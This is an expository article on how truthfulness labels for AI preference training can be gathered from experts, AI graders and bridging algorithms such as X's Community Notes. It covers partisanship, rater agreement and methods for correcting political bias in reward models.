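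The main argument for having experts decide what is true is that they do more work on each claim. The fact-checkers in the study by Allen and colleagues could spend up to 30 minutes researching an article, while the laypeople spent about 36 seconds. Critics can also examine and challenge the evidence behind a recorded verdict, which they can't do when a rater only clicks "better".

Expertise doesn't necessarily remove political bias. Suppose that every expert leans left with the usual shift of 0.59 but has a discernment of 2.5, compared with 1.10 for ordinary raters on easier claims. When a truth and a falsehood favor opposite sides, these experts pick the falsehood 1.4% of the time if the truth favors the left and 8.8% if it favors the right, compared with 12% and 36% for ordinary left-leaning raters. The experts make far fewer errors, but they are about six times as likely to err when the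 truth favors the right, compared with about three times for the ordinary raters.

### How often do experts disagree?

Allen and colleagues hired three fact-checkers with more than 2,000 hours of logged experience between them. After practicing on 20 of the 207 articles, the fact-checkers worked independently on the rest. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 overall, 0.69 for the 98 nonpolitical articles and 0.56 for the 109 political ones.

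The fact-checkers also classified each article as true, misleading, false or impossible to tell. All three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed for 42.0%, and all three differed for 8.7%. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.38.

These figures show the risk of treating one expert's judgment as ground truth. If a developer picked one of the three experts at random for each article, the other two would agree on a different category for 14% of the articles, and no category would have a majority for another 9%. A second expert would disagree with the first about the category 37% of the time.

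The disagreements don't seem to come from carelessness, because the fact-checkers had reasons for them when the researchers discussed differences with them during the practice round. Experts might agree more often about single claims than about whole articles, since whether an article is misleading or false is often debatable. But other comparisons of fact-checkers show similar disagreement. Allen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.66 between the verdicts of PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, and one as low as 0.47 in another comparison of well-known fact-checking organizations.

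Averaging several experts helps. If their errors are independent and equally large, a standard formula estimates how closely the average of $k$ experts would match the consensus of a very large group of similar experts:

$$\text{correlation with the consensus} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two individual experts.

| Experts | Political articles (ρ = 0.56) | Nonpolitical articles (ρ = 0.69) |
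|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

By this estimate, a developer needs five experts to label political articles as well as three label nonpolitical ones. But the consensus can still be wrong. If the experts share a political lean, hiring more of them makes the labels more consistent but doesn't remove the lean.

### Are fact-checkers partisan?

Many Americans, including 70% of Republicans in the survey mentioned earlier, think fact-checkers are biased.

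Critics often support the charge by counting verdicts. A columnist in The Intermountain (2025) counted 68 PolitiFact checks of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of 2025. PolitiFact rated 85% of the Republican claims mostly false or worse, but only 39% of the Democratic ones. *Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) found a smaller imbalance for 2009 to 2013. PolitiFact checked about 2,200 Republican statements and 1,200 Democratic ones, and rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones half true or worse.

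Such counts can't establish bias, because Republicans may have made more false claims. PolitiFact may also have chosen weaker claims from Republicans, or judged equally accurate claims more harshly when a Republican made them.

*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) examined only whom fact-checkers choose to check. The researchers counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the many it never checked. Members averaged 0.38 checks per year. Republicans received 0.03 more checks per year than Democrats (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) after controlling for leadership, media coverage, online activity and other factors. Congressional leaders received about two more per year than other members, and 20% of members accounted for 90% of the checks.

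The study makes a large party gap unlikely, at least for Congress. The interval still allows a moderate one, since 0.16 is more than 40% of the average. The data excluded presidents, governors and candidates from outside Congress, which may partly explain why the result differs from the raw counts. Between 2009 and 2013, for example, Republicans had a crowded presidential primary, while Barack Obama had no serious challenger in his own party.

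The study also can't show whether the fact-checkers' verdicts were fair. Greene and colleagues note that fact-checkers might rate equally truthful statements differently depending on the speaker's party, but the study did not test this.

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois try to infer fact-checkers' motives from a mathematical model. In the model, an impartial checker wants only to catch falsehoods. If one party's claims were false more often, the checker would focus on that party until its politicians became more careful, and would then find equal shares of falsehoods on both sides. PolitiFact's shares are unequal, which doesn't fit this prediction. The gap could reflect either a strong bias in favor of Democrats or a mild preference for catching Democrats, who would then lie less. This conclusion depends on politicians changing their behavior when they expect to be checked. The model also assumes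 that checkers can't influence the verdict, so it doesn't test whether verdicts are fair.

For truthfulness labels, fair verdicts matter more than fair selection of claims, because the developer chooses which claims to send to fact-checkers. Selection becomes important if the developer trains on a fact-checker's archive, since archives differ considerably. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* found that only six of the 11 statements that PolitiFact rated half true or worse in President Biden's first 100 days also appeared in *The Washington Post*'s list.

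A developer can test its own experts by giving them the same claims with different party names attached. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) describes a similar test with ten human coders and 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. The coders rated a statement as more favorable to immigration when it was attributed to the Greens and less favorable when it was attributed to the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two center parties had no effect. Although the coders judged the statements' stance on immigration rather than their truth, the result is a reason to hide party names from experts wherever the claim still makes sense without them.

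People who distrust experts may still be persuaded by their corrections. In *Trust the crowd*, Phan Vu and Saling (2026) showed 102 X users six posts about homelessness, four of them false. Half the participants then saw corrections styled as Reuters fact-checks, and half saw corrections styled as Community Notes, X's crowdsourced notes. Average belief in the false posts fell from 55% to 49% with the expert corrections and from 55% to 47% with the crowdsourced ones, with no significant difference between the two.

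The researchers wrote both kinds of correction themselves, so the experiment compared how persuasive the two sources were, not how accurate they were. They chose homelessness as the topic because it is not especially divisive, and only 31 participants were conservative. The source might matter more for corrections about immigration or election fraud.

### How accurate are AI graders?

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, had 15 models predict PolitiFact's verdicts on its six-level scale. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here weights each level equally. Without outside information, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and the best model reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

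The 0.90 figure overstates how well the model could check claims, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The model mainly had to find the right summary and repeat its verdict, much as some crowd workers in the Udine experiments relied on PolitiFact. The models date from early 2025 or before.

Newer systems do better than earlier ones when they aren't given the verdict, but they still make many mistakes. In tests by Chen and colleagues on 491 claims from fact-checking organizations, the best system, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was 76.9% accurate. Finding evidence seems to be the main difficulty. Earlier systems scored between 54.2% and 72.8% when they had to search for evidence, and over 81.6% when they were given evidence that people had collected.

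Models do better on direct factual questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 88.1% on questions about emerging news, and about 95% for the best models. Even recent models can still misread sources. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test in which recent models from four leading companies summarized documents, and 6.5% to 19.2% of the summaries, depending on the model, contained claims that the source document didn't support. The test concerned writing rather than grading, but a grader with the same weakness could support a wrong verdict with a convincing-looking citation.

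Human experts sometimes disagree with one another, so 100% agreement with them is an unrealistic target. In a sample of 100 posts, *@Grok Is This True?* found that the chatbots Grok and Perplexity matched fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% and 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' 64.0%, although a sample of 100 could easily miss a gap of several points.

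AI graders may also help developers decide which claims need an expert. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three PhD students classify texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and more often than crowd workers did. The models disagreed most on texts the students also disagreed about. The task was to apply a set of coding rules, so the result may not fully apply to judgments of truth.

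### Do AI graders have a political lean?

Many chatbots show a left lean, which could also affect their grading. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three models with different political leans judge three test answers. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, the clearly left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The balanced answer may actually have leaned slightly left. If it didn't, all three judges made a similar mistake, and their high agreement in the main test (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91) would not have revealed it.

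A grader's political lean can also vary by topic. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, the model Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. A test of a grader's average lean could therefore miss errors on individual topics.

Party names affect AI graders as well as people. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the Austrian statements to four models, including GPT-4o. Adding the Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17 percentage points more likely, and even the names of the center parties had an effect. The researchers conclude that party names influenced the models more than the human coders, but that result depends on the statistical method. For the models, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 46 points in one analysis and 14 in another, compared with 22 for the human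 coders.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that four models agreed closely with one another about statements when the source was hidden. When the researchers attributed the statements to Chinese authors, all four models agreed with the statements less. The newer Claude model in *Poli-Bias* hardly reacted when researchers hid country names. The problem may therefore vary between models, but hiding names from an AI grader takes almost no effort.

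*@Grok Is This True?* found that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts on X inaccurate more often. Professional fact-checkers and crowds have shown the same pattern. Grok's developer configured it to give conservative answers, so its ratings are unlikely to reflect a deliberate left-wing bias. The two models could still have learned similar associations from their training text.

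Developers can also change a grader's political lean on purpose. He, Horne and Nevo (*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, 2026) made left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers from the same GPT-5.1 model by changing its instructions and the news sites it could search. Participants changed how much they trusted headlines even when the fact-checker's verdict was wrong. If experts react similarly, they should record their own verdict before they see an AI grader's.

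### Whose labels do AI graders match?

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared three models' labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness with those of individual people. The models agreed with people of different genders, races and education levels about equally often, with at most about a five-point advantage for any group. Agreement depended far more on how much people disagreed with each other about a text. But the researchers didn't test whether the models agreed more with liberals or conservatives, and none of the labels concerned truth.

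Overall agreement can also hide errors in opposite directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small models on labeling tweets. One labeled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, exactly the correct share, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. All three models understated opposition to abortion. With ordinary instructions, their estimates of the share of tweets opposing it ranged from 28% to 44%, while the correct share was 67.5%. These models are much weaker than leading ones, but developers should still measure any grader's errors separately for claims that favor each side.

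### How raters' bias can return through the grader

Replacing human raters with an AI grader doesn't necessarily remove human judgments from the labels, because most chatbots have gone through preference training. If the raters' politics affected that training, the chatbot may repeat their errors when it grades answers, and the next model is then trained on those labels.

Automation can even make some of those errors more consistent. Suppose a grader has learned only from the 80/20 panel in the worked example and always picks the answer with the higher reward. The table shows how often the panel and the grader pick the true answer.

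| Claims | Truth favors | Panel | AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (d′ = 1.10) | Majority | 83% | 100% |
| Easier | Minority | 69% | 100% |
| Hard (d′ = 0.3) | Majority | 67% | 100% |
| Hard | Minority | 48% | 0% |

The grader removes the panel's random errors, which improves most labels. But on hard claims where the truth favors the minority, it picks the falsehood every time because the reward model scores the falsehood slightly higher. Rerunning the grader or taking a vote among 100 copies of it gives the same wrong label.

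Real graders also learn facts in pretraining and can search for evidence, so they would get many of these claims right. Giving them good sources should reduce the influence of the earlier raters. Using graders from several companies helps only if they make different mistakes, and the shared result in *PoliticsBench* suggests they sometimes make the same ones.

### Cost and coverage

Experts can check only a small fraction of what models write. According to DeVerna and colleagues, PolitiFact's archive contained 25,224 items after 17 years. Grok and Perplexity received about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks on X in eight months of 2025. An AI grader can also be inexpensive. The small model GPT-4o mini was 3.4 percentage points more accurate with the news agency's instructions than the larger GPT-4o was without them, and it cost about 61% less.

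Balanced crowds are also cheap and can come close to fact-checkers' accuracy. Allen and colleagues put the cost of a ten-person crowd at about $0.90 per article, at 2020 pay rates. If three experts each earn $30 an hour and spend 30 minutes on an item, they cost $45 in total.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, 5,000 of which contain checkable political claims. AI graders disagree about 1,000 of these. The developer sends those 1,000 to experts, along with 200 chosen at random from the remaining 4,000.

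| Method | Cost of human work on 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Crowd of ten for each | $4,500 |
| Three experts for each | $225,000 |
| AI graders, with three experts for 1,200 | $54,000 |

A crowd would take longer to compare two long answers than to rate a headline, so the crowd's real cost would be higher. The 200 random checks add $9,000 to the combined method, but without them the developer would never find the claims that all the graders get wrong in the same way.

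## Does requiring agreement across political lines produce truer labels?

Experts can check only a small share of claims, so most labels will still come from ordinary raters. Bridging aggregation combines their ratings so that approval counts most when it comes from people who usually disagree. An answer that only one side likes gets a low score, even if that side has far more raters.

The largest test so far is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows the ones that raters on both political sides support.

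Twitter started the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and politics affected it from the beginning. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that users' partisanship predicted their judgments better than the content of the tweets and notes did. Users were more likely to challenge tweets from the other side and to call the other side's notes unhelpful.

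MIT Sloan reports that researchers asked professional fact-checkers about 57 tweets that Birdwatch users had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the users in 86% of cases. That is a lenient standard, since fact-checkers often disagree, but it suggests that users who went looking for errors on the other political side still often found real ones.

Birdwatch originally recommended a note for display when at least 84% of raters called it helpful, so a political side that supplied nine out of ten raters could get a note displayed without any support from the other side.

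### How the Community Notes model works

Twitter replaced this rule in early 2022 with a statistical model, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, where "helpful" counts as 1, "not helpful" as 0 and, in later versions, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The term $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient or strict the rater is compared with others. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints with zero in the middle. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, $i_n$, is the approval that remains after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint, and X uses it as the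 note's score.

The model estimates every term from the ratings, without data on who is liberal or conservative. It does this by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept (including $\mu$) but only 0.03 times the square of each factor.

The heavier penalty on intercepts makes the model attribute approval to viewpoint where possible. For example, if all of a note's raters come from one side, with a factor of +1, and all rate it 1, then $i_n + f_n$ must be about 1 to fit their ratings (taking $\mu$ and $i_u$ as zero for simplicity). The penalty is smallest when $i_n$ is 1/6 and $f_n$ is 5/6, so the note scores about 0.17 however many people on that side approve of it. With equal penalties, it would score about 0.50. If raters from the other side also rate it 1, viewpoint can no longer explain the approval,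 and the score rises to nearly 1.

X publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or below counts as "not helpful", and notes in between need more ratings. The 2022 version ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had made fewer than ten. It also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the eventual outcome less than 66% of the time. X has since added other conditions, including a limit on how far a published note's factor can be from zero.

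### Two answers, two winners

A developer could score AI answers the same way. Suppose 80% of a rater panel has a factor of +1 and 20% has a factor of −1, again with $\mu$ and $i_u$ at zero and leaving out the penalty for now.

| Answer | Rating by the majority | Rating by the minority | Panel average | Intercept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

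For answer A, the model must satisfy $i + f = 1.0$ for the majority and $i - f = 0.2$ for the minority, which gives an intercept of 0.60 and a factor of 0.40. Answer B has a factor of zero because both sides rate it the same. A has the higher panel average, but B has the higher intercept.

In this simple case, the intercept is the average of the two sides' ratings, so weighting the panel for political balance would give the same result. The model's advantage is that the developer doesn't have to ask raters about their politics or assign moderates to a side. The penalty also protects against a note or answer that only one side has rated, which weighting can't do.

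### A divisive truth looks like a divisive falsehood

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether fraud changed the result of the 2020 US presidential election. Answer A is that it didn't, and that courts and recounts found no fraud on that scale. Answer B is that many people have concerns about elections and that officials take those concerns seriously. A answers the question truthfully, but if the two sides give the ratings in the table, bridging rewards B, which evades it.

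A false answer that flattered the majority could also receive ratings of 1.0 and 0.2, which would give it the same intercept as the true answer, 0.60. Nothing in the formula represents truth, so the model can't determine whether an answer that only one side accepts is true.

The intercept can still contain information about truth if raters on both sides have some discernment. If both sides judge like the hypothetical rater from earlier, and "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, the average intercept is 0.70 for true claims and 0.30 for false ones, whichever side the claims favor. For the hard claims, the averages are 0.56 for true claims and 0.44 for false ones.

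Requiring agreement across political lines, or bridging, should favor truth on average when raters judge one claim at a time and both sides do better than chance. It is most likely to fail when one side firmly rejects a fact and there is a vague alternative that offends nobody, which chatbots can almost always produce.

### Are the selected notes better?

Twitter's team tested the model by showing notes to samples of Twitter users. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note selected by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes selected by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%, the same as notes overall. The model's notes also seemed more helpful than the alternatives to both parties, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

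Those figures probably overstate the advantage. The team used the December survey to choose among several algorithms, and the one that scores best in such a comparison often does so partly by chance. In a new survey in April 2022, the model's notes reduced agreement by 26%, although that survey also used different notes and a lower cutoff score.

These results also concern persuasion. Lowering belief in a tweet is an improvement only if the tweet is misleading and the note is accurate. The survey didn't measure whether the notes were accurate.

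*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the rule change. Ten evaluators judged a random sample of 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher for helpfulness on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The new rule also classified a smaller share of notes as helpful or not helpful.

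Helpfulness is an imperfect measure of accuracy even when raters have no political motive. *Beyond the Crowd*, a study of notes on health misinformation, reports that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. If both sides make that mistake, bridging counts their agreement as evidence of quality.

### Accurate notes that nobody sees

X publishes few of the notes that volunteers write. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that only 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 reached "helpful" status, after an average delay of 26 hours. They also cite a study of misleading posts for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 74% of those posts, the notes never appeared to ordinary users.

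Many notes receive too few ratings, and others receive plenty of approval but only from one side. X has a filter that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarized, even if most raters liked them.

In preference data, the equivalent of a withheld note is an answer without a usable label. If a developer dropped such answers from the training data, the model would get the least guidance on the questions that divide people most.

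Real data can't show how often the algorithm makes mistakes, because nobody knows each note's true helpfulness. Truong and colleagues therefore ran X's public code on simulated ratings. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In larger simulations that copied the uneven spread of ratings on X, with an average of 92 per note, it withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition tested. Missing ratings probably explain much of the difference, though the simulations also differed in how much the notes varied.

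The algorithm withheld more than 80% of helpful notes when raters differed widely in leniency. When notes were highly polarized, nearly 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful. Both kinds of error rose when raters mostly chose to rate notes from their own side and fell when they mostly chose notes from the other side. A minority of raters can also distort the results through deliberate manipulation.

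These error rates depend on a strict cutoff. A simulated note counted as helpful if its true intercept was at least 0.4, so estimating a note at 0.39 when its true intercept was 0.41 counted as an error. The simulations also used helpfulness as the standard, so they show how well the algorithm identifies helpful notes but don't test whether those notes are true.

### Does the model find party lines?

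The model learns whichever disagreement among raters best explains their ratings, and that disagreement doesn't have to be political. On X, it is mostly political. *Two Fault Lines* cites a comparison of the factor the model learned on X with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries, which found that the factor aligned with left and right.

A single axis doesn't capture all the disagreement, however. *Two Fault Lines* refitted the model with two axes to 212.9 million ratings. The larger axis matched left and right. The paper interprets the other, which was nearly as large, as trust in institutions such as health agencies, official statistics and mainstream news. Adding this second axis improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen, while a third added little.

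Two conservatives may disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. If both approve of a note about vaccines, they have agreed despite that difference, but a model with a single political axis treats them as people who usually agree. If conservatives and liberals who trust the agency like a note, and those who distrust it reject the note, the model simply rates it as less helpful.

X publishes far fewer notes of that kind. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right, it published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the rejected notes may have been worse for other reasons. But many factual corrections rely on official sources, so requiring approval from people who distrust those sources could block well-supported corrections.

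With chatbot ratings, the model might find a division among raters that is unrelated to politics. Volunteers on X choose posts that they consider misleading, and many of these are political. A preference dataset also contains recipes, code and emails, and its raters may disagree most about length or tone. The model would then reward agreement between people who like long answers and people who like short ones, and the political bias would remain. To avoid this, a developer would have to fit the model to political answers separately and check that the factor it finds is related to politics.

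### Do raters start to conform?

In September 2022, the program began letting new volunteers write notes only after enough of their ratings had matched the eventual outcomes. This may reward careful raters, but it also rewards people who guess the outcome.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such guessing in ratings from June 2022 to May 2023. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 users active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes.

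The researchers conclude that minority raters adapted strategically to the majority. The timing is consistent with this, but in November 2022 the program also began showing ordinary users notes under posts, which could have attracted different volunteers and changed how existing ones behaved. The researchers found that established users' viewpoints shifted differently from those of newcomers, so a change in membership is unlikely to be the full explanation.

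Bertani and colleagues found a similar decline in polarization after the bridging model arrived in early 2022, but they interpret it more favorably, suggesting that the model encouraged people to judge notes beyond their usual political boundaries. In their data, the share of negative interactions between contributors also rose from 32% to 39%, although these interactions followed party lines less closely.

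If raters have become fairer, their labels should be more accurate. But if they are predicting the outcome, one side is copying the other, so agreement between the two sides is no longer independent evidence. Neither study checked the ratings against facts, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

A developer can reduce the risk by not tying raters' pay or future work to agreement with the bridging score. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent their ratings are after the model accounts for their leniency and viewpoint, so that reliable raters keep their influence even when they disagree with others. Their method predicted unseen ratings better than the existing algorithm, although a rater can be consistently wrong.

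### Training a model to win agreement

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using the ratings to train language models, under the name reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Several of them work on Community Notes at X. Their proposal has three main steps:

1. Train a reward model to predict how different types of users would rate a note.
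2. Combine the predicted ratings to estimate the note's intercept.
3. Train a language model to write notes with high estimated intercepts.

(*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on scientific citations, which doesn't involve agreement between political sides.)

This differs from ordinary RLHF because the reward is no longer the average rater's preference. Suppose a model can give only answers A and B from the example and starts by giving each half the time. Under the earlier formula, with β = 10, training on the panel average would make it give A 80% of the time, while training on the intercept would make it give B 73% of the time. That is an improvement if B is a clear and fair answer, but if B is the evasive answer about election fraud, the training has taught the model to avoid the question.

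Li and colleagues foresee notes that are bland and inoffensive, and notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. A capable model could assemble convincing evidence for a false claim, and raters on both sides might accept it. They suggest rewarding new styles and approaches as well as high scores, which could make the notes less bland but wouldn't make them more accurate. They also suggest giving raters AI assistants that argue for and against a note.

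A developer could instead check accuracy first, through evidence or expert review, and use bridging only to choose among the answers that pass. For the election question, an answer would first have to say correctly whether fraud changed the result. The bridging score could then favor the version that explains this without insulting people who believed otherwise.

### How AI-written notes fare

X began letting AI systems write notes in 2025, but people still do all the rating. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. One model searched for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. They compared the AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. The table shows the average percentage of ratings that were "helpful".

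| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher than the human notes, but the advantage was about twice as large among left-leaning raters as among right-leaning ones. Human notes were almost equally popular with the two sides, while AI notes were 6.4 percentage points more popular on the left. An answer can therefore gain approval from both sides and still widen the gap between their ratings.

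The AI writer's choice of sources may have contributed to that gap. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for human writers, who more often cited posts on X. Li and Bakker didn't test whether these choices explain the gap.

Although the AI notes had better ratings, X published only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the publication rates were almost equal (27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human notes). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18).

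By contrast, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that X published AI notes at a higher rate than human notes. Of the 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, X published 18.0%, compared with 8.9% of human notes. For political notes, the rates were 15.8% for AI and 5.7% for humans. The analysis did not limit the comparison to notes on the same posts, so part of the difference may come from the choice of posts. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer to the human writers but covers only one AI system.

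Neither study measured whether the notes were true. The R Street Institute also found that raters often rejected AI notes that were factually accurate. Their most common reason for calling an AI note unhelpful, given in about half of cases, was that the post didn't need one. Some of these notes corrected jokes. If a developer treated "not helpful" as "false", such ratings would train a model to treat correct statements as false.

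The field results also don't show what RLCF would do, because Li and Bakker instructed existing models to write. Training a model directly on the intercept would push it much more strongly toward writing what raters like.

### When each answer has few ratings

Published notes have often had dozens of ratings, while an answer in a preference dataset may have only one. The next table shows the scores of answers A and B with X's penalties of 0.15 and 0.03. The raters' factors are still +1 or −1 and are supplied to the model in advance.

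| Ratings for each answer | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the majority side | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| One, from the minority side | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| One from each side | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Four from the majority and one from the minority | 0.58 | 0.67 |

With a single rating, the winner depends on which side the rater comes from. If the developer picks one rater at random from the 80/20 panel, A wins 80% of the time, so bridging does not reduce the majority's influence on that comparison. Getting a rating from each side matters more than the total number of ratings. Two ratings are enough to reverse the order if they come from opposite sides, but four may not be enough, because there is a 41% chance that four raters drawn at random from this panel all belong to the same side.

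The model also has to learn each rater's viewpoint from their other ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model treats newcomers as neutral until it has enough data. In the example, a rating of 1 from a known partisan gives an answer a score of 0.16, but the same rating from a newcomer with a factor of zero gives it 0.87. X guards against this by requiring minimum numbers of ratings, but a developer who applied the same minimums to typical preference data would have to discard most of it.

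Goyal and colleagues' method estimates how closely each rater's judgments follow the quality scores, after removing the effect of viewpoint, and gives the more informative raters more influence. On heavily rated notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the score a note would get with many ratings, since the data contain no independent record of truth. A reduction of that size would help with a panel of ten or 20 raters, but it can't supply the other side's judgments when only one political side is represented.

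The reward model in RLCF could fill some of those gaps by predicting how raters from the missing side would have rated an answer. But it would probably predict their reactions to tone better than their reactions to a specific fact, so it might score a true statement in partisan language as low as a false one.

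## Can training correct for raters' politics after the labels are collected?

Replacing a large set of comparisons from a panel that leaned one way politically would be expensive. Three main methods correct for the lean during training instead. The developer can model each rater or group separately and then combine the models, train on pairs of answers that differ only in an unwanted feature, or build the reward from scores on separate written criteria.

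| Method | What it must know about raters | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Who gave each label | Enough labels from each rater or group, and a rule for combining them |
| Matched pairs | Nothing | A way to change the unwanted feature and nothing else |
| Written criteria | Nothing | Reliable scores for each answer's accuracy and political lean |

### A separate model for each group

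The Bradley–Terry formula gives an answer the same reward whoever rates it. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each rater a reward function instead:

$$r_i(x,a) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(x,a)$$

Here $\psi(x,a)$ is a list of numbers describing answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta_i$ is a list of rater $i$'s weights on those numbers. The model learns $\psi$ from everyone's labels, so it needs each rater's own labels only to learn $\theta_i$. If one of the numbers measured political slant and another measured accuracy, liberals and conservatives could have opposite weights on slant but both have positive weights on accuracy. When individual raters have given too few labels, the method groups similar raters and learns one reward function per group.

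The method requires a record of which labels came from the same rater, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that preference datasets don't reliably include this. It can group raters by their choices, much as the Community Notes model does, so it doesn't require their party affiliations. In both cases, the groups may reflect a disagreement unrelated to politics. If a panel has no conservatives, the method can't learn what conservatives would have chosen.

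Suppose the developer in the worked example knows which raters belong to the 20% minority, trains one reward model on each side's labels, and averages the two rewards. On easier claims, the model trained on labels from the side the truth favors gives the truth a reward 2.02 higher than a falsehood from the other side. The other model gives it a reward 0.58 higher. The average gap is 1.30, whichever side the truth favors. On hard claims, the average gap is about 0.35. These gaps are close to those from a balanced panel (1.16 and 0.31), though the minority's model would be less precise because it learns from fewer labels.

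As with a balanced panel, the two sides' biases cancel only if they are equally strong. The two models' gaps differ by 1.44 on the easier claims, but the labels don't show how much of that difference is due to each side's bias.

Averaging is also only one way to combine raters. In an example from Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, 23 people rank three options:

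| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

If each person gives two points to their favorite and one to their second choice, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Under instant runoff, C drops out first because it has the fewest first-choice votes, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third method compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no option beats both of the others. The method then discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B comes first.

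Conitzer and colleagues point out that training a single reward model on everyone's labels combines raters' preferences in a way that is hard to inspect. They expect input from diverse people to improve feedback about truthfulness, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. But for a factual question, the best rule for combining labels is the one most likely to give the correct answer, which may not be the one that satisfies the most raters.

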